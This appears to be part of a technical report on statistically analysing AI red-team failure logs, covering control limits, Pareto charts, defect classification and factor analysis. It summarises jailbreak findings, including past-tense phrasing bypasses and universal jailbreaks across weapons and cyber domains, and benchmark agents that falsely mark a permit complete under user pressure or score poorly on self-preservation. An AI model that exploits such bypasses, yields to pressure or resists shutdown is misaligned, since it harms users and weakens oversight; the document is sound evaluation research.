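Small categories make all of this unreliable. Suppose nine categories have a true failure rate of 6% and one has a rate of 12%. With 200 prompts per category, the 12% category exceeds the upper limit about half the time. With 20 prompts per category, the limit rises to 23%, so a category needs at least five failures to exceed it. The 12% category does so only about 8% of the time, though a defect as large as model B's would still exceed the limit about five times in six. With 20 prompts, the lower limit is also below zero, so no category can be flagged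 as unusually safe.

The chi-square test does a little better, detecting the doubled rate about 59% of the time with 200 prompts per category. Reaching 80%, a common target, takes about 300 prompts per category.

Detecting a difference between categories takes far more prompts when failures are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of telling a model with a 1% failure rate from one with a 0.5% rate. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 22.6%. The same arithmetic applies to comparing two categories.

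### Many comparisons at once

Ten categories form 45 pairs. If the true failure rates are all equal and an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, on average 2.25 pairs will look different by chance. Comparing only the categories with the highest and lowest observed rates doesn't avoid the problem, because the analyst picked them for being extreme.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* compares three pairs of variants in six categories, and notes that it made no correction. Correcting for these 18 comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0028. A difference on chemical and biological requests, at p = 0.0006, would still be well below the threshold, while one on cybercrime, at p = 0.003, would be borderline. Pavlou and colleagues consider Bonferroni too strict for comparing hundreds of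 surgeons, and suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged surgeons who are false alarms. Either method works when there are ten categories and one has a large spike in failures.

Limits at three standard errors are already strict. At a true rate of 6%, a category of 200 prompts lands outside them about 0.2% of the time, so a test run with ten categories raises a false alarm about 2% of the time. With 20 prompts per category, between 5% and 6% of such runs raise one. Manktelow and Seaton (2012) point out in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* that no limits can have an exact false-alarm rate when the data are whole-number counts.

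### When counts scatter more than luck allows

The control limits assume that failures behave like tosses of a biased coin. Real counts often vary more than this assumption predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. It appears when prompts share something, such as a seed (hence the design effect), or when many small influences make the true category rates differ. Differences in difficulty between prompts don't cause it on their own if the testers draw the prompts independently.

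Pavlou and colleagues examined 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals. Even after adjusting for patients' risks, they found that the variance was 4.39 times what the common-mean model predicts. The ordinary limits flagged several hospitals, while limits about 2.1 times as wide (√4.39) flagged two, one of which had fewer deaths than expected.

Correlation between models' replies to the same prompt can determine whether differences across categories are significant. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards, giving 192 replies per hazard. The share of unsafe replies to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. The rates across all eleven hazards give a χ² of 76 on 10 degrees of freedom, far above the 18.3 needed for significance. But all eight models answered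 the same prompts, and a prompt that gets an unsafe reply from one model will often get one from another. If replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 4.5 and χ² drops to about 17, which is no longer significant. At a correlation of 0.3, χ² would be about 25, which is still significant.

A beta-binomial model builds the extra scatter in. It treats each category's true rate as a random draw from a beta distribution with mean μ, and the variance of the count becomes

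nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same category. With 200 prompts, a ρ of just 0.01 triples the variance and raises the upper limit from 11% to almost 15%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this structure for subdomains that vary around the rate of a larger domain. If a log doesn't record which prompts share a seed, an analyst can follow *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which groups prompts by similarity of meaning and assumes one success rate per group.

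Quality engineers have a simpler adjustment, the p′-chart. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, recommends measuring the scatter instead of assuming it. The engineer expresses each rate as a number of standard errors from the mean, averages the differences between neighbouring points and divides by 1.128, then multiplies the width of the limits by the result, σz. On a factory chart the neighbours are successive batches, but failure categories have no natural order. If model B's bad category comes first or last in the list, the upper limit is 14.9%, and anywhere else it is 23.7%. A rate of 33% exceeds both limits, but it is hard to justify a limit that changes with the order of the list.

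An analyst can avoid the ordering problem by estimating the scatter from all the categories together, usually as χ² divided by its degrees of freedom. For model B that is 287/9, or about 32. Limits widened by a factor of √32 reach 34.5%, so the category that fails a third of its tests now falls within them. The same would happen with any ten categories, because when all ten are used to calculate the standard deviation, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

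Pavlou and colleagues warn that extreme units can mask themselves in this way. One remedy is Winsorising, which replaces the most extreme values with the next most extreme before estimating the scatter. It brings model B's upper limit back to about 15%. Another is to decide in advance how much variation between categories is tolerable. With either remedy, the chart tests whether any category is unusual given how much categories normally differ, rather than whether all the rates are equal.

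### Partial pooling

Hierarchical models estimate the rates themselves. An analyst could assign all ten categories the overall rate, which is complete pooling, or accept each raw rate as it stands, which is no pooling. Partial pooling moves each raw rate pᵢ some of the way towards the mean:

estimate = p̄ + w(pᵢ − p̄), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates and s² is the variance due to sampling. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this approach for language model evaluations because it gives steadier estimates than either extreme, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

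For model B, w is about 0.97, and the bad category's estimate moves only from 33% to 32%. If the same rate came from 20 prompts, the estimate would move to about 26%. Model A's rates vary less than we would expect from sampling alone, so the estimate of τ² is zero and every category's estimate is exactly 6%. This means only that the data show no sign of differences, not that the categories are perfectly even. Reporting a range of plausible values for τ would better reflect the uncertainty.

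Pooling also assumes that the categories resemble one another, which analysts can check. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five tasks, fitted some models that treated the tasks as independent and others that partially pooled them. It chose a pooled model after comparing how well each predicted held-out data.

### Categories with no failures

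If a category's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent prompts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 1.49%, so a category with no observed failures may still fail up to about 1.5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n for n independent prompts. If the 200 prompts were ten variants each of 20 seeds, and the variants of each seed always passed or failed together, the exact bound would be 14%.

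If a model has a true failure rate of 1% in each of ten categories, and each category is tested with about 200 prompts, there is about a three in four chance that at least one category will show no failures.

For rare and catastrophic harms, a clean record shows very little. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

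Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 200 prompts and a p of 1%, Λ is 0.37, which lowers a 50% prior probability for the worse hypothesis to about 27%. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.90 and the same prior falls only to 47.5%.

To keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, a tester needs about 300 prompts if the true failure rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is one in 1,000, and about 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the worse hypothesis if the harm is rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

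Benchmarks can still be useful under Kaur's argument. When the suspected failure rate is high enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, because the worse hypothesis predicts several failures. With 200 prompts, this holds above a rate of about 0.35%. Below that, a single failure is stronger evidence.

Tests that better separate unsafe models from acceptable ones could help more than additional prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of one in 1,000. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the red team sends. Kaur chose the 90% and 10% figures as an illustration, and measuring the 90% would require a model already known to have the dangerous capability.

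### What an even result leaves open

A non-significant test doesn't prove that rates are equal. *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases* (2025) found no significant difference in how often attacks succeeded across models or types of attack (χ² = 0.45, p = 0.93), but cautioned that practical differences might remain. If the true rates in the ten-category example varied around 6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, the chi-square test would miss the variation about three times in four.

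Large-scale hospital data show the same thing. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 Dutch intensive care units over eleven years. About three-quarters of the yearly results fell within the narrower control limits, but even among these results, death rates differed between units by more than chance could explain. For two similar patients in two randomly chosen units, the odds of dying were typically about 13% higher in the higher-risk unit. Some units stayed near the upper control limit for years without being flagged as outliers.

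Repeated testing can expose a category like that. If model A fails 18 of 200 prompts in a category, the result is within the model's limits. If it fails 18 of 200 on each of five fresh sets of prompts, the total is 90 failures in 1,000, or 9%, which is four standard errors above 6%.

A team that wants to claim that failures are evenly spread has to decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate, then show that every category is within that margin. Model A's worst category, with 15 failures, could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 4.6% to 12%, so these results can't support a claim that every category is within four points of the average.

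Even exactly equal failure rates would not show whether the failures share a cause. A 6% failure rate on each of ten topics could come from one weakness that affects them all or from ten unrelated gaps that each affect one topic. The probability of any given table of counts is the same in both cases, so no test of the table can distinguish them, however many prompts it includes.

Ten unrelated gaps can end up the same size because of how developers repair and release models. Developers who keep repairing the worst category, or who release a model once every category is below a threshold, will level the rates whatever the causes are. If each rate were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 12%, a table as even as model A's would appear less than once in 1,000 times, but that calculation assumes that nothing pushes the rates together.

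The MLCommons results show this problem in real data. When Maple and colleagues added jailbreak attacks, the average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and the range across hazards narrowed from 19 percentage points to 8. They explain that the attacks disguise requests so that models no longer recognise them, which would be a shared cause. But their automated judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled sample. That rate must have been lower in the benchmark as a whole, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all replies to attacks. Still, false alarms across every hazard would raise the lowest rates most, which would also narrow the range. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the table, such as whether failure rates in different categories rise and fall together across many models.

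## Where failures cluster: by topic, attack technique, language and origin

A log of failures can be sorted by harm topic, but also by language, phrasing, attack technique if the tester used one, and origin in the model's training. Failures spread evenly over topics may come almost entirely from one technique, which would suggest a shared cause that a count by topic could not reveal. Software engineers have sorted defects in several ways at once for decades, and their experience shows how counting can mislead as well as help.

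### Pareto charts and the vital few

The usual tool is the Pareto chart, which *Revising the Pareto chart* (Wilkinson, 2006) defines as a bar chart of frequencies sorted by frequency. The most popular version puts the tallest bar on the left and adds a line for the running total. Engineers read it from the left to decide what to repair first. They hope to find the "vital few" causes, a term that *Pareto Analysis*, a university teaching page, links to an old adage that 20% of the causes produce 80% of the reported problems.

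In the previous section's examples, model B had 66 of its 120 failures in one category. Its Pareto chart would start with a bar at 55%, followed by nine bars at 5% each. Model A's tallest bar would reach only 12.5%.

Failures in a small log look concentrated even when no category is more prone to failure than the others. If ten failures fall at random into ten categories, the probability that each category gets exactly one is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.0004. On average, three or four categories stay empty, and the two categories with the most failures hold 48% of the total. With 120 failures, the top two hold about 27% on average, which is much closer to the 20% they would hold if failures were spread evenly.

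Sorting adds to the illusion, because sorted bars slope downwards whatever the data. The statistical software company SAS describes Wilkinson's remedy, which is to mark on the chart the range of bar heights expected if all categories were equally likely. If ten failures fall at random across ten equally likely categories, the tallest bar reaches four or more about 13% of the time and five or more less than 2%. So a category with four of the ten failures is weak evidence of a local defect.

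### Where software faults cluster

Fenton and Ohlsson made the first systematic test of the 80/20 rule for software in 1998, on two releases of a telephone switching system. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the test on three telecommunications projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) added five releases of another switching product. The table gives the share of faults found in the modules, or separate units of a program, that had the most faults.

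| Study | Faults found before release | Faults found after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% in the worst 20% of modules | 80% and 100% in the worst 10% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63% to 70% in the worst 20% | 80% to 88% in the worst 20% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63% to 80% in the worst 20% | 58% to 81% in the worst 20% |

Faults clustered in every project, though usually less than the adage predicts. Module size doesn't explain the clustering, since the 20% of modules with the most faults before release made up only 23% to 39% of the code.

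The studies disagree about whether the modules with faults before release also have them afterwards. In the two releases Fenton and Ohlsson studied, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, which summarises their work, concludes that many faults in a module before release are more likely a sign of thorough testing than of poor quality. In the replications, by contrast, only 2% to 36% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. Galinac Grbac and colleagues note that neither earlier study had data on testing effort, which could account for the difference. Clusters of failures in red-team logs could also reflect where testers put the most effort.

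*Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (Walkinshaw and Minku, 2018), a larger study, examined bug fixes from 100 active GitHub projects. On average, the most frequently fixed 20% of files were involved in about 80% of the fixes. But most fixes changed several files, and the 80/20 rule held only if each file changed in a fix counted as a separate defect. When a fix involved one of the top files, usually fewer than half the files it changed were in the top 20%. All the files involved in 80% of the fixes made up a median of 32% of a project's files, and 47% or more in a quarter of the projects.

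The same applies to counts in a safety log, because one weakness can produce failures under many topics. Suppose a model handles long conversations badly, which causes three failures in each of ten topics, including fraud. A gap in its training on fraud causes another 20. Fraud then has 23 of the 50 failures and every other topic has three, so a team that sorted failures by topic would start with fraud. But long conversations caused 30 of the failures, and the fraud gap caused only 20. The team would see the larger problem only if it had recorded each conversation's length.

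Walkinshaw and Minku also conjecture that most of the files at the top of the list are there because many other files depend on them, so programmers have to adjust them whenever they repair something elsewhere, and not because they are especially defective. They left this for later work to test. If they are right, a harm topic could have the most failures for a similar reason. Fraud requests, for example, might expose a model's weak refusal training, poor handling of some languages and gaps in its knowledge of local scams, and extra training examples about fraud would address only part of that.

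### Recording the type and the trigger

IBM researchers dealt with the counting problem by giving each defect more than one label. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, proposed labels that together point to the part of the development process that needs attention, as coordinates on separate axes locate a point. The two main labels are the defect's type and its trigger.

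A programmer who has just fixed a defect chooses one of eight types to describe the repair, such as "function" if it needs a formal design change, "assignment" if it takes a few lines to set a value correctly, or "timing" if the program was mismanaging shared resources. Chillarege and colleagues preferred this to asking where a defect came from. They considered answers to that question opinions, whereas programmers know what they have just changed.

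Each defect type is associated with a stage of development. A function defect, for example, points to high-level design even if testers find it years later. In a healthy project, reviewers find most function defects early, and timing defects become more common in the final tests. Therefore, if the mix of types during final testing looks like the mix expected much earlier, the product has probably moved on too soon.

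The trigger is the condition that exposed the defect, such as a heavy workload or an unusual sequence of commands. It reflects the testing more than the product, so if a whole class of triggers is missing from the log, the testers may never have tried those conditions.

Chillarege's *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* describes a pilot on part of an operating system. Testing found about 800 defects, almost half of them in the last six or seven months, when the product should have been stabilizing. The rising count alarmed the developers, but they couldn't tell from it what to do. When the researchers sorted samples of the defects by type, they found that function defects had grown to almost half of the total in that last period. This suggested reviewing the design again, rather than the more obvious response of more testing. But the team did this analysis in hindsight, on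 a project it had chosen because it knew the project had gone badly. The pilot shows that the warning pattern was present in the data, but not how often a similar pattern would be a false alarm.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applies the method to AI-generated code, mapping the warnings of code-checking tools to ODC defect types and comparing the mix with that in human-written code. Safety failures are harder to label by type than program bugs, because developers often repair a language model by retraining it on a mixture of new data and may not know afterwards which part of the mixture fixed a given failure. The trigger is easier to label, since testers know which language and technique they used.

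### Sorting the same failures several ways

AI safety testers have started to separate these labels. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues define a hazard as the harmful outcome and an attack category as the mechanism a tester uses to cause it. They treat the two as independent because testers can use one mechanism to target every hazard and many mechanisms to target the same hazard. They also give a model each of their 264 prompts in both plain and altered forms, so a change in the failure rate reflects the attack rather than a different set of requests.

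Without such a design, the effect of one axis can look like the effect of another. Suppose an attack technique succeeds 40% of the time on every topic, and plain requests succeed 5% of the time. Testers use the technique on 80 of 100 weapons prompts and 20 of 100 fraud prompts, and send the rest as plain requests. They can expect 33 failures on weapons and 12 on fraud, so the model will seem to have a local defect in weapons even though topic makes no difference. If the testers didn't use every technique equally often on every topic, an analyst can still compare topics within each technique.

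Failures can also cluster by model, and averaging over models can hide this. In the MLCommons benchmark, the overall rate of unsafe replies rose by 7.57 percentage points under attack. Maple and colleagues report a rise of about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies that the five larger ones changed by about −0.5 points on average. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may have been robust, misunderstood the altered prompts, or refused anything that resembled an attack. The even spread over hazards under attack was therefore an average over models that behaved very differently, so diagnosing any one of them requires a breakdown of that model's results by hazard.

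Developers can also sort failures by the stage of training at which they first appear, which outsiders usually can't do. A typical model first learns from a large body of text, then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, and may then train further on specialised work such as coding. A developer who has kept a copy from each stage can run the failed prompts on all of them. If a prompt fails on every copy, the safety training probably never covered it. If it passed after the safety training but failed after the coding stage, the coding stage is the most likely cause. This comparison is the closest counterpart to IBM's link between a defect's type and a stage of development. Copies from before the safety training are of little use, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse will fail most of the prompts.

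Adding axes also means making more comparisons, which raises the risk of false alarms. It also leaves fewer tests for each combination. Ten topics, eight techniques and five languages make 400 combinations, so 1,000 tests spread evenly would put only two or three in each. It makes sense to choose a few axes in advance and check any surprising cluster on fresh prompts.

### Tense and language

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested whether models respond differently to the same harmful request in another language or tense. They wrote 60 requests based on West African threats, such as local kinds of fraud. Each request was written in English and in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. In each language, it had past, present and future versions and a fourth that mixed time periods. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus each answered all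 480 versions. Overall, only 35% of the 1,440 replies were safe. The table shows how that figure varies when the replies are grouped in different ways.

| Sorted by | Highest share of safe replies | Lowest share of safe replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English, 36.0% | Hausa, 34.4% | 2 |
| Harm category | Information operations, 42.1% | Financial crime and social engineering, 33.3% each | 9 |
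| Model | Claude 4.5 Opus, 40.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 26.7% | 14 |
| Tense | Future, 57.2% | Past, 15.6% | 42 |

These failures vary much more by tense than by harm category, and this holds in each of the three models. The four harm categories all had failure rates between 58% and 67%. GPT-5.1 gave safe replies to 60.0% of future-tense requests and 15.8% of past-tense ones. Said and Sani conclude that the models use a rule of thumb that anything presented as history is probably harmless. That would be a systemic weakness, because it doesn't depend on the topic. A team that sorted the failures only by harm category might miss it and patch each category separately.

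The gap between languages looks small when the models are pooled because their differences nearly cancel. GPT-5.1 gave safe replies to 45.4% of English requests and 30.8% of Hausa ones, while Claude was safer in Hausa, at 44.6% against 37.1%. The effect of language also depends on tense. In the present tense, GPT-5.1 gave safe replies to 61.7% of English requests and 30.0% of Hausa ones, but in the past tense the figures were 16.7% and 15.0%. Better Hausa training might help a great deal with present-tense requests and hardly at all with past-tense ones, and neither a table by language nor a table by tense would show this.

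Said and Sani stress that safety ranged from 8.3% in the worst configuration (Gemini, English past tense) to 76.7% in the best (Claude, Hausa future tense), a ratio of 9.2. Because the two configurations use different models, this ratio reflects differences between models as well as the effect of phrasing. Within a single model, the ratio was between about four and six, which is still large for a change of wording.

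Sampling error is a bigger concern when comparing categories than when comparing tenses, because every request appeared in every tense, while each harm category had only about 15 original requests. The true category rates could be more uneven than the measured ones.

The meaning of a failure may also change with tense. A question about how people did something in the past can be a real question about history, and the answer may be less useful to a criminal than an answer to a present-tense request. Said and Sani regard past-tense and present-tense requests as equally open to misuse. If some aren't, part of the 42-point gap comes from the test, not the models. Errors by the automated judge are a less likely explanation, since it agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270 replies. However, it was more lenient towards Gemini 3 Pro than a second judge was.

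All three models failed on 41.7% of the 480 prompts. If they had failed independently at their own average rates, this would have happened on about 27% of the prompts. Allowing each model a separate rate for each tense raises the expected figure to about 31%. So tense explains roughly a third of the excess, and the rest must come from something else common to the prompts that all three failed on, such as schemes that none of the developers covered in training.

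### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on only one request may exploit a small gap, but if it works on most requests in a domain, those failures share at least the weakness it exploits. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

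In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber (full results in their 2026 technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of known components and had experts assemble another 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
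|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's own tools. In the cyber domain alone, the figure for Grok 4.5 was $24. The $14,000 is an estimated lower bound for models on which the search found nothing, so it doesn't show that a universal jailbreak exists at any price. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful.

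These totals avoid the double counting that affected the software studies. A jailbreak that is universal in three domains counts once in a model's total and three times in the breakdown by domain. The announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report's definition requires an attack to be universal in only one.

The number of domains a jailbreak works in is a clue to whether the weakness behind it is local. Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in a single domain, while many more of the experts' worked in three or more. If one attack works for explosives, chemistry and hacking, the weakness is hard to explain by a gap in the training data on any one of them. A jailbreak that counts as universal in only one domain is less reliable evidence of a local weakness, because of the 75% threshold for universality. An attack that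 succeeds on 80% of cyber requests and 70% of requests in the other four domains would count as universal only in cyber, although all five domains plainly share the weakness.

The two search methods had similar patterns of success, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model. Timm and colleagues infer that the experts were improving attacks on the same weaknesses, not finding new ones. The close match makes it less likely that the pattern across domains only reflects how the attackers chose to work, though both methods built their attacks from the same pool of components.

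A comparison of two versions of Grok shows what a local repair looks like in such data. The experts' attacks included ten that were universal in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. An improvement in something all five domains depend on should have lowered those counts too. This suggests that the newer model has better protection for biology specifically and that the weakness behind the other jailbreaks remains.

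### Sorting agent failures by mechanism

Topic labels are less useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or databases. An agent can do damage while handling a harmless request, so researchers have started sorting agent failures by what went wrong in the process.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,072 scenarios, 67 for each of 16 failure mechanisms. The models acted as agents in simulated workplaces while another model, playing a user, pressed them to cut corners. A judge model rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. Unsafe rates were highest when agents were misled by false information in their surroundings (77.9%), became unstable over long tasks (71.5%) or drifted from their original objective (67.7%). Rates were lower when the rule was explicit, such as stopping on command or staying within permissions.

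The researchers ran every scenario twice, once telling the agent that it was trusted to work independently and once warning it about risks and forbidden actions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most areas, but for most models it had little effect on failures involving misleading information or long tasks. If a general lack of caution caused all the failures, the warning should have helped more evenly. The uneven effect is some evidence that the failures have at least two causes. An intervention like this usually gives better evidence about causes than a count of failures does.

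However, the mechanism labels describe how the researchers designed each scenario, and an agent can fail in a way they didn't intend. In one scenario about building permits, a summary states that all inspections are complete, but the source records show that a fire-safety check is still pending. The agent looks up the records, but marks the permit as finished anyway after the user presses it about a deadline. Jia and colleagues file this under misleading context, a label that is closer to a trigger than to a type in IBM's terms. Yet the agent had seen the correct information, so giving in to pressure, which their scheme lists elsewhere, seems at least as good a description.

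*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels each unsafe run on three axes: where the risk entered, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted. The collection has 1,000 simulated runs, 497 of them unsafe. It tests how well other models can judge these runs, not how often agents fail.

GPT-5.4 was fairly good at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, with an F1 score of 76.7% (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). It was much worse at explaining the unsafe ones. It identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of them, the harm in 30.2% and the agent's mistake in only 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 kinds of mistake would be right about 7% of the time. A small model trained for this kind of diagnosis did better on the source and the harm, at 46.8% and 40.6%, but identified the mistake in only 16.5%.

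Some of these errors may come from the labels themselves, which depend on fine distinctions. Five reviewers checked the whole collection and changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five runs, but they corrected the detailed labels on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

Errors on this scale can hide a real cluster. Suppose all of an agent's failures came from one kind of mistake, and a judge identified it 13.5% of the time and spread its wrong answers evenly over the other 13 kinds. The true kind would get 13.5% of the labels and each of the others about 6.7%, so the results would show only a slight lean toward the mistake behind every failure. A judge that favours one wrong answer would create a false cluster. Labels that testers set themselves, such as language, technique and conversation length, don't have this problem, so it is safer to start with them and have people read a sample of the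 failures before relying on any chart of mechanisms.

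## Whether failures in different categories share an underlying factor

Comparing results from many models can help show whether failure categories share a weakness, which one model's table of failures can't show. If the models that fail often on fraud also tend to fail often on weapons and self-harm, something connects those categories. Psychologists have studied such connections since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general ability explains why pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others.

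### Factor analysis

Spearman's method, factor analysis, starts from the correlations between categories, calculated across models. It tries to explain them with a few latent factors, meaning quantities that nobody observes directly. With a single factor, a model's standardised score in a category is

score = λf + e,

where f is the model's level on the shared factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly the category depends on that factor, and e is everything particular to that model and category, including luck. Language models take the place of pupils and tasks take the place of exam questions, an analogy that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes as mathematical rather than cognitive.

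If a single shared factor is all that connects the categories, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings on it. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for fraud, 0.8 for weapons, 0.7 for self-harm and 0.6 for privacy. Fraud and weapons then correlate at 0.72, and self-harm and privacy at 0.42. An analyst works in the other direction, from correlations to loadings. The three correlations among fraud, weapons and self-harm, for example, give the square of the fraud loading as 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. Adding a fourth category makes it possible to test whether one factor is enough. If self-harm and privacy correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.42, it would not be, because those two categories would have to share something else.

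A squared loading is the share of a category's variance that the factor accounts for. In this example, the shares average 57.5%. Many studies instead use principal component analysis, a similar method that also counts some of the variance particular to each category. It would give 67% for the same correlations, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

Random data also produce a first component of some size, so analysts often run a parallel analysis. They repeat the calculation on random data of the same dimensions and keep only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those from the random data. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, in units of one category's variance.

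### Item response theory

Factor analysis usually works with scores for whole categories. Item response theory, which examiners use to design school and professional tests, works with individual answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability (here, how safely it behaves), b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty passes half the time. Discrimination determines how quickly that probability changes as ability moves away from b.

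| Prompt | b | a | Safer model (θ = 1) passes | Less safe model (θ = −1) passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Hard | 2 | 1 | 27% | 5% |
| Sharply discriminating | 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of passes and failures, which allows comparison between models that answered different prompts. The estimates can also separate models whose raw scores are nearly equal. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the formula to six safety benchmarks. On a set of 1,000 human-written attacks, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Estimates near the top of that range depend on very few failures, since a model that responds safely 99.9% of the time has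 failed one of the 1,000 prompts.

The formula gives each model a single θ. That is reasonable only if one factor explains most of the differences between models, so analysts need to check for such a factor before applying the formula to a mixed set of safety tests.

### One factor or several

Three studies from 2026 checked for a shared factor and reached different answers. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattering the user, deceiving people and protecting private data. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5. Across models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and they averaged 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the next only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%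 of the variance.

Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, out of a maximum of 1, as evidence that the behaviours measure one thing. But alpha rises with the number of behaviours. If the 37 behaviours formed two unrelated groups, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and zero between them, alpha would still be about 0.92. The parallel analysis is better evidence, because only the first component passed it.

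The exception was self-preservation, which had a loading of −0.113. Petrova and Burden's rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that the better models did slightly worse on this test. Petrova and Burden read it the opposite way, as a sign that generally well-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves. The squared loading is only about 1%, and with 24 models a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that self-preservation scores have little to do with the rest, so a good general score is no reason to skip testing for self-preservation.

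Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found more than one factor underlying models' results on eight benchmarks. They collected replies from 192 models, estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm", but consider it well established only that there are at least two.

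Another reason to doubt the third factor is that it may partly reflect how refusals are scored. It rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight that detect refusals by matching set phrases. Models that refuse in unusual words would score badly on both.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied only harmful requests. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in 18 harm categories, each in ten languages, and sent every version ten times to 61 model configurations. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. On another multilingual set, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

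| Study | Models in the analysis | What they were tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 37 behaviours | First component 60%, second 8% |
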